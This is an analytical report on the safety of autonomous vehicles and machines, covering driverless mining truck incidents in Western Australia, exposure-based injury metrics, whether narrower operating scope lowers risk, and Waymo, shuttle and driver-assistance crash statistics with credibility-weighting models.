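### A turn that existed only in the control system

The water-cart collision happened on a night shift. A water cart is a truck that sprays mine roads to keep the dust down. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* gives the sequence of events. (WorkSafe WA is the state's workplace safety regulator.)

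A control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right and drive a loop that would place it under an excavator. The loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked the new intersection on the ground. A water cart was coming from the opposite direction, and its driver did not know the truck was about to turn. The driver tried to get out of the way, and the truck detected the cart, but the truck was traveling at about 40 kilometers per hour and couldn't stop in time.

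The cart had a screen that displayed the truck's planned path, but a driver had to look at it at the right moment, and that meant looking away from the road. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe another case in which a driver distracted by such a screen came within about four meters of a driverless truck.

The most common problem in the regulator's public summaries is a vehicle with a human driver entering the path assigned to a driverless truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving driverless trucks in the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021. Of these, 18 were of this kind, and seven of the 18 ended in a collision. The summaries do not include operating hours.

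People may also take more risks once they trust the trucks to stop. In January 2018, a driverless truck braked for a light vehicle at an intersection, but the vehicle drove on and passed less than 10 meters in front of the truck. The driver didn't report the event, and the mine learned of it only from the truck's recordings. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver was relying on the truck to stop. On a wet road, the truck might have slid into the vehicle.

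### Trucks that can't see a wet road

Wet and slippery roads were the most common hazard for driverless trucks at Jimblebar, accounting for 27% of their incidents. According to Pascoe and colleagues, the trucks cannot detect that a road is wet. They depend on traction control and on staff who set lower speed limits in the affected areas. A human driver can see the rain, slow down and warn other drivers by radio.

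In March 2019, after the study period, heavy rain fell at Jimblebar, and an empty driverless truck slid out of its lane and collided with a loaded one. Mining Technology, an industry news site, reports that the trucks were moving at 14 and 27 kilometers per hour and that no workers were nearby. The state's director of mine safety said that BHP had not lowered the trucks' speeds for the unexpected rain, and the state issued the mine an improvement notice.

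This was a clear case of distribution shift, on a site where BHP controlled the roads, traffic and map but not the weather. In other incidents, trucks slid on roads that the mine's own water carts had just sprayed, so rain is not the only cause. After one of these incidents, engineers found from the truck's data that the truck had operated as designed.

Rain also creates extra work for the people who supervise the trucks. One controller Pascoe interviewed supervised 25 trucks on average, with one assistant, and had to plan all the trucks' work. When a storm starts, many roads may need new speed limits at once, much as Waymo's cars all needed help during the San Francisco blackout. Linking rain gauges to automatic speed limits would reduce this work, but it would not help on a road that a water cart had just sprayed.

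### Machines that start again

On December 29, 2019, two driverless trucks at a mine in Western Australia drove off while workers were boarding them. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, the trucks had stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and the mine had sent workers to drive them away manually.

The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the system kept a safety zone around each of those vehicles. Everyone had assumed that the trucks themselves were disconnected and could not move on their own. Staff switched off the equipment in the disconnected vehicles one by one. When they switched off the last vehicle's equipment, its safety zone disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous task.

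Each truck sounded its horn twice and moved forward. One worker got into the cab of one truck and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past. Nobody was hurt, but such trucks can weigh around 400 tonnes.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary stop that ends when its cause disappears, and no component failed when they moved. The workers should have boarded them only in "suspended" mode, but they didn't notice the lights on the trucks that indicated the mode. The trucks also couldn't detect a person about to climb aboard. An external switch that disabled the truck before anyone could reach the ladder would be safer than a light that people have to notice and interpret.

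A similar accident happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. Mining Monthly reports that an excavator operator left the cab after a driverless truck lost its connection. The connection returned while the operator was walking back, and the truck reversed into the excavator. The operator was unhurt. In February 2019, a driverless truck at the Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia also reversed into a parked truck after regaining its connection.

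The forklift death in Layne's review followed the same sequence. A worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker. In each case, the machine had only paused but looked as if it were safely off.

A machine that is working normally can also endanger a person who enters its area. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, an excavator moved into the strip where a semi-autonomous bulldozer was working. A rule prohibited this, but no collision avoidance system was running. The trainee supervising three bulldozers from a remote station was dealing with a fault on another one. The bulldozer reversed into the excavator and continued toward its programmed position, hitting the excavator several times over about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

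### Counting entries instead of hours

Most of these cases involve someone entering a machine's space, while the wet-road collisions came from a change in conditions. For entries, operating hours are a poor measure of exposure, because a robot that works alone behind a fence all night adds hours but hardly any opportunity to hurt someone. A better calculation is

injuries per year = entries per year × chance that the machine can still move × chance that it then hurts someone

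Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers enter a robot's cell 1,000 times a year, the robot can still move during 1% of those entries, and it injures someone in 5% of those cases. That makes 0.5 injuries a year. If the robot jams half as often and workers enter only 500 times, the injury rate falls to 0.25 a year. If workers instead lock the power off so reliably that the robot can move during only 0.1% of entries, the rate falls to 0.05.

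If the robot ran for twice as many hours with the same number of entries, the injury rate per hour would halve, but each entry would be just as dangerous. The same problem applies to humanoids working behind barriers.

Companies could fairly easily count how often people enter through gates with electronic locks, and mines could count how often staff board a driverless truck. None of the injury studies from factories, warehouses or mines includes such a count.

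## Does a narrower scope predict lower risk?

Operators restrict machines because they expect restricted machines to hurt fewer people. One way to test this is to check whether the same system causes fewer injuries per mile or per hour in a setting with a narrower scope. The rate matters because a restriction that reduces use also reduces the total number of injuries, even if the machine is no safer while operating.

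A machine's scope can be narrow in four ways: fewer places, fewer tasks, lower speed or force, or fewer untrained people nearby. Few machines are narrow in all four ways.

| Machine | Places | Tasks | Speed or force | Untrained people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle on a fixed route | One short route | Driving | Low | Many |
| Waymo taxi | Mapped parts of some cities | Driving | City traffic, and freeways for a year | Many |
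| Car with Level 2 assistance | Almost any road | Driving, while a human supervises | Up to freeway speed | Many |
| Driverless mining truck | One site | Hauling | Very high force | Few |
| Humanoid in a mall show | One stage | One routine | Often unrestricted | Many, including children |
| Factory arm in a cage | One cell | A few movements | High force | Almost none |

Limiting a machine to fewer places and tasks should make it fail less often. Limiting its speed or force reduces the harm when it hits someone, and keeping people away reduces the chance that it hits anyone. Humanoids that perform at shows are limited only in their places and tasks, and most of the known humanoid injuries happened at these shows.

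### Why narrowing should help, and how it can fail

A small domain is easier to test. Suppose a shuttle route has 20 intersections, and engineers want to test each one under 10 combinations of weather and light, with 20 traffic patterns for each combination. That makes 4,000 cases, few enough to simulate each one many times. A city with 10,000 intersections would need 2 million. Even on a short route, though, people can still do things that the 20 traffic patterns don't include.

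Low speed also makes it easier to stop safely:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At a deceleration of 3 meters per second squared, a shuttle moving at 10 kilometers per hour stops in 1.3 meters, while a car moving at 40 miles per hour (64 kilometers per hour) needs 53 meters. These figures exclude the distance traveled while detecting the hazard, which also increases with speed.

Stopping doesn't always prevent a collision, though. In Las Vegas in November 2017, a truck reversed into a shuttle carrying passengers. The shuttle was moving at less than 1 mile per hour when its attendant pressed the emergency stop, according to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*. Nobody was hurt. Backing away might have avoided the contact, but the attendant needed a hand-held controller to reverse the shuttle, and METRO Magazine reports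 that it was in a storage space at one end of the cabin. The operator later let attendants keep the controller within reach.

A narrow domain also has more edges for its size. Rain, a closed street or a lost network connection can put a machine outside its domain without anyone having decided to send it there:

injuries = miles inside × rate inside + exits × chance of injury per exit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives a million miles in a wide domain, with one injury per million miles inside it. The fleet leaves the domain 100 times, and one exit in 1,000 leads to an injury, so the expected total is 1.1 injuries. A narrower domain halves the rate inside to 0.5, but the fleet now leaves it 1,000 times. If the risk per exit stays the same, the expected total rises to 1.5.

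Leaving the intended scope matters most if the machine can't detect that it has done so, like the mining trucks that couldn't sense wet roads. People can also rely too much on a boundary, like the mine driver who apparently counted on a driverless truck to stop.

### Waymo in new cities and on freeways

Waymo's expansion is the best available test because the company and the basic design stay the same as the scope widens. Phoenix is its oldest driverless market, while Austin and Atlanta are the newest of the five areas in its published comparison. Austin's injury rate is slightly below Phoenix's, and Atlanta's is somewhat above it. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven injury crashes, so the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 1.67 per million miles. The true rate could be anywhere from well below Phoenix's to three times as high.

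Counting all reported crashes seems to give a much clearer result, but that result depends on estimated mileage. For June 2025 to April 2026, Jang calculates 10.15 crashes per million miles in Austin and 2.90 in Phoenix. He estimated each city's miles from its share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. This method undercounts miles, and so overstates the crash rate, in a city where the fleet has recently grown. Jang allots Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period, but totals Waymo has since published imply about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone.

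January to April would account for two thirds of those miles, or nearly 7 million. Austin probably added at least 6 million more between June and December 2025. Its 74 crashes over 13 million miles would be 5.7 per million, almost exactly Jang's average for the four cities. The apparent increase in crash rate in a new city therefore seems to come mostly from the mileage estimate.

The comparison still has several confounders:

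- Waymo entered the newer cities with later software.
- It chooses which cities to enter, and so far it has avoided snow.
- Its charts leave out cities with too few miles for statistics, so the first months in a new place are missing. The federal files already include Waymo crashes in Dallas, Houston, Nashville and several other cities outside the comparison.

Waymo's record is evidence that a careful company can add cities without a visible rise in injuries, but not that the same software would be as safe in a city chosen at random.

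Expanding to freeways changed both the type of road and the speed. Without a published freeway crash rate, outsiders can't tell whether injuries per mile rose or fell. But the wider scope did introduce a new hazard, as the cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

Cruise and Waymo reported no crashes with injuries during their driverless pilots, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024). Cruise then expanded its service in San Francisco, and one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise's pilot was weak evidence of safety because it covered so few miles.

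### How far an old record carries into a new city

An insurer that has to set a price before a fleet has driven much in a city needs to decide how much to rely on the fleet's record elsewhere. Jang's paper of June 2026 starts from the Bühlmann–Straub formula, which actuaries have used since 1970:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate
Z = w / (w + K)
K = E[σ²(θ)] / Var[μ(θ)]

Z is the credibility weight of the city's own record, and w is the city's exposure in millions of miles. θ is the city's unobserved underlying risk. μ(θ) is the long-run crash rate at that risk, and σ²(θ) is the variance of the observed rate around μ(θ) for one unit of exposure. E is the average over all cities, and Var is the variance between them. K is therefore large if each city's observed rate varies a lot around its long-run rate, and small if the long-run rates differ a lot between cities.

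Jang doesn't print K, but his weights for all four cities imply a value of about 56 million miles.

| Miles driven in the new city | Weight on its own record | Weight on the old cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10 million | 15% | 85% |
| 56 million | 50% | 50% |
| 200 million | 78% | 22% |

Suppose the fleet has 120 reported crashes in its first 10 million miles in a new city, or 12 per million, while the average elsewhere is 5.59. The estimate is

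0.15 × 12 + 0.85 × 5.59 ≈ 6.6 per million miles

That weight is surprisingly low. By the Poisson formula, 120 crashes are compatible with a rate between about 10 and 14, so chance can't explain the excess. The weight is small because Jang also measures how much each city's rate varied between quarters and software versions, and adds that variation to the Poisson noise.

His fuller model, which estimates software effects separately, leads to a different weight:

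Z = N × τ² / (N × τ² + 1)

N is the number of crashes in the city, and τ measures how widely the logarithms of the cities' rates spread. Jang's estimate of τ, about 0.38, gives a city with 120 crashes a weight of 95%. This version averages the logarithms of the rates and gives an estimate of 11.5 per million miles, nearly twice the first.

The choice between 6.6 and 11.5 depends on what the insurer expects to change. The insurer should give the old cities' records a large weight if a new software release is likely to remove the cause of the extra crashes, but rely mostly on the city's own record if its streets are the cause. For next month's price, with the same software on the same streets, 11.5 is the better guess.

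Jang also tries to give more weight to old cities that resemble the new one. A neural network compares features such as road layout, population density and past human crashes, and gives each pair of cities a similarity s between 0 and 1. With a single old city to learn from, the variance that remains is

σ² × (1 − s²)

where σ² is now the variance of the city effects before any comparison. Boston and San Francisco have a similarity of 0.87, so San Francisco's record would remove about three quarters of the variance. The standard deviation would still be half as large as before.

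Learning how similar the cities are hasn't improved the predictions so far. Jang predicted crashes in each of the four cities from the other three. The model with learned similarities did slightly worse than one that treated all cities as equally alike, though both did far better than a single rate for every city. His simulations suggest that detecting a benefit would take about twelve cities.

The paper's forecasts for new cities also look far too low. They are 0.68 reported crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, while the lowest rate in any existing city is 2.90. Jang appears to have left out the effect of the current main software version, which multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise the forecasts to about 4.2, 6.0 and 7.2.

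Even corrected forecasts would be for reported crashes, which outnumber liability claims by more than ten to one. Jang also acknowledges that road features and human drivers' crashes may not capture hazards specific to driverless cars, such as construction zones. Two cities could have similar roads and human crash records but differ greatly in how often crews close lanes at short notice.

### Shuttles, taxis and driver assistance

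If a narrower scope meant lower risk, slow shuttles on fixed routes should have the lowest crash rate on public roads, followed by taxis in mapped areas and then by driver assistance that works almost anywhere. The largest shuttle record comes from SHOW, an EU project that ran from 2020 to 2024. *SHOW Supporting Automation in Public Transport* (2026), a review by the international public transport association UITP, reports 72 vehicles, 166,383 passengers and 24 trials, 20 of them in open traffic.

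Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Automated Shuttles on Traffic Safety*, list ten minor accidents and two very minor injuries, both to safety drivers. They attribute most of the accidents to other road users. In Linköping, Sweden, shuttles collided with a bus and a truck near a bus station, and in Klagenfurt, Austria, one accident involved a lawn tractor. One apparent exception was in Salzburg, where a shuttle steered itself into the oncoming lane.

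Neither source gives the total distance. If each of the 72 vehicles drove 50 kilometers a day for 200 days, the fleet covered about 450,000 miles. The rates would then be

accidents: 10 / 0.45 = 22 per million miles (95% interval 11 to 41)
injuries: 2 / 0.45 = 4.4 per million miles (0.5 to 16)

Waymo reported fewer than six crashes per million miles in 2026, and its injury rate is 0.67 per million miles. The shuttles' injury rate is higher, but the difference could be due to chance, since 0.67 lies within their interval. To match Waymo's rate with two injuries, though, the shuttles would have had to drive 3 million miles, which at 10 kilometers per hour would have kept every vehicle on the road for 18 hours a day for a year. The shuttles almost certainly didn't do better per mile than Waymo's taxis, despite their much narrower scope.

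That doesn't mean the narrow scope made the shuttles dangerous. Operators tend to confine the systems they trust least, so a narrow scope often indicates weaker technology. UITP concludes that driving without human supervision on open roads "remains a distant goal", which fits the vehicles in its project but not Waymo's, which had driven 271 million miles that way by then. The shuttles also nearly always had someone on board who could get hurt, while Waymo's cars drive many of their miles empty. Some of the ten accidents happened under manual control, and nobody has checked whether all ten would meet the US reporting criteria.

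The shuttle injuries were at least mild. In Vienna, a woman walked into the side of a shuttle moving at about 7.5 miles per hour and hurt her knee, according to The Drive's *NAVYA Shuttle Incidents Show Risks Of Even A Low-Speed Rush To Autonomy*. Walking into a car moving at 30 miles per hour could easily have injured her more seriously.

Low speed can also provoke other drivers. In simulations by Oikonomou, Sekadakis and colleagues (*Analyzing the safety effects of different operating speeds for an autonomous shuttle*, 2025), shuttles at 15 kilometers per hour caused more traffic conflicts than shuttles at 30 or 45. Faster shuttles also had fewer conflicts in the real pilots, where drivers often overtook illegally when a shuttle made an unscheduled stop. Slowing a machine down seems to make severe conflicts less common but mild ones more common.

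The SHOW sites differed enormously from one another even though most ran slow vehicles on short routes. Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis, in *Evaluating Safety Performance of Automated Shuttles Through Hard Braking Analysis*, counted 4,820 hard brakings, meaning decelerations above 3 meters per second squared, in 1,796 days of operation at ten sites. The daily average ranged from fewer than 0.1 in Linköping to more than 15 in Klagenfurt. Each extra kilometer per hour of average speed went with 34% more hard braking. (Their table gives this as 0.155 extra events a day, but it seems to have swapped two rows. The 0.86 in the 2024 presentation fits the model's coefficients.)

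However, hard braking is a questionable proxy for crash risk. Linköping and Klagenfurt had two accidents each, although they were at opposite ends of the range for hard braking.

Driver assistance has the widest scope and the highest raw crash count. Companies reported more than 2,400 crashes with driver assistance from July 2021 to November 2023, against nearly 340 with automated driving, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper rightly attributes much of this difference to the larger number of cars with driver assistance. Tesla's figures show fewer major collisions with its supervised system than with manually driven Teslas, but nobody can separate the effect of the system's wide scope from that of human supervision.

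### Open streets and closed sites

The shuttle project also allows a small comparison of open and confined sites. None of its ten accidents happened at the Madrid bus depot or at the two French industrial sites, Les Mureaux and Escrennes. If each accident had been equally likely to happen in any of the 24 trials, there would still have been a 26% chance that none happened at those three sites. The two French sites were the only ones where shuttles carried passengers without an operator on board. At Escrennes, staff supervised two shuttles from 400 kilometers away.

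Hard braking, however, was more common at the confined Madrid depot than in Tampere, Finland, where the shuttles ran in ordinary traffic. After adjustment for speed and acceleration, the Madrid depot had about 26 times as much hard braking as Linköping, Les Mureaux about 15 times as much, and Tampere about four times as much. But Madrid used a converted minibus and a 12-meter bus, which may have braked more abruptly than purpose-built shuttles.

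Comparing streets with mines first requires a common unit, because road safety researchers count miles and mines count hours:

injuries per million hours = injuries per million miles × average speed in miles per hour

The average speed must include time spent at red lights. If Waymo's taxis average 15 miles per hour, their injury rate of 0.67 per million miles becomes 10 per million hours. At 10 miles per hour it would be 6.7, and at 20 it would be 13. Under the assumptions above, the shuttles had nearly four times as many accidents per mile as Waymo's taxis, but only about 50% more per hour, at about 140 per million hours against 90.

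| Vehicles | Injuries per million hours | What counts as an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis, at 15 miles per hour | 10 | Anyone hurt in a crash, whoever caused it |
| Human drivers on the same streets, at the same speed | 57 | The same, with a correction for unreported cases |
| Driverless trucks at Jimblebar | 6 | Drivers or technicians, including during repairs |
| Trucks with drivers at Jimblebar | 233 | Drivers or technicians, including jolts in the seat |

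The reported incident rate for truck drivers on closed mine roads is four times the rate for car drivers on city streets, but the difference in definitions could explain the entire gap.

Incident rates from mines are even less comparable with those from public roads. Driverless mine trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, 87 times Waymo's injury rate, but most of those incidents were logged automatically by software, whereas a driverless taxi that drifts over a lane line without hitting anything generates no federal report.

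Contacts between vehicles allow a closer comparison. The driverless trucks had 66 contacts with other machines per million hours, with a 95% interval of 45 to 93. Jang's average for Waymo, 5.59 reported crashes per million miles, converts to 84 per million hours. The definitions still differ, since Waymo no longer has to report some minor bumps, and the mine data are from 2014 to 2018. But there is no sign that the confined trucks hit things much less often per hour.

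Mining trucks also encounter far fewer objects they could hit than taxis do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxi encounters 500 other vehicles in an hour and a mining truck encounters 20. The taxi would have 0.17 contacts per million encounters and the truck 3.3, about twenty times as many. On those numbers, the mine's safety would come from keeping traffic away from the trucks, and a mine that let in more vehicles would lose part of that protection even if the software stayed the same.
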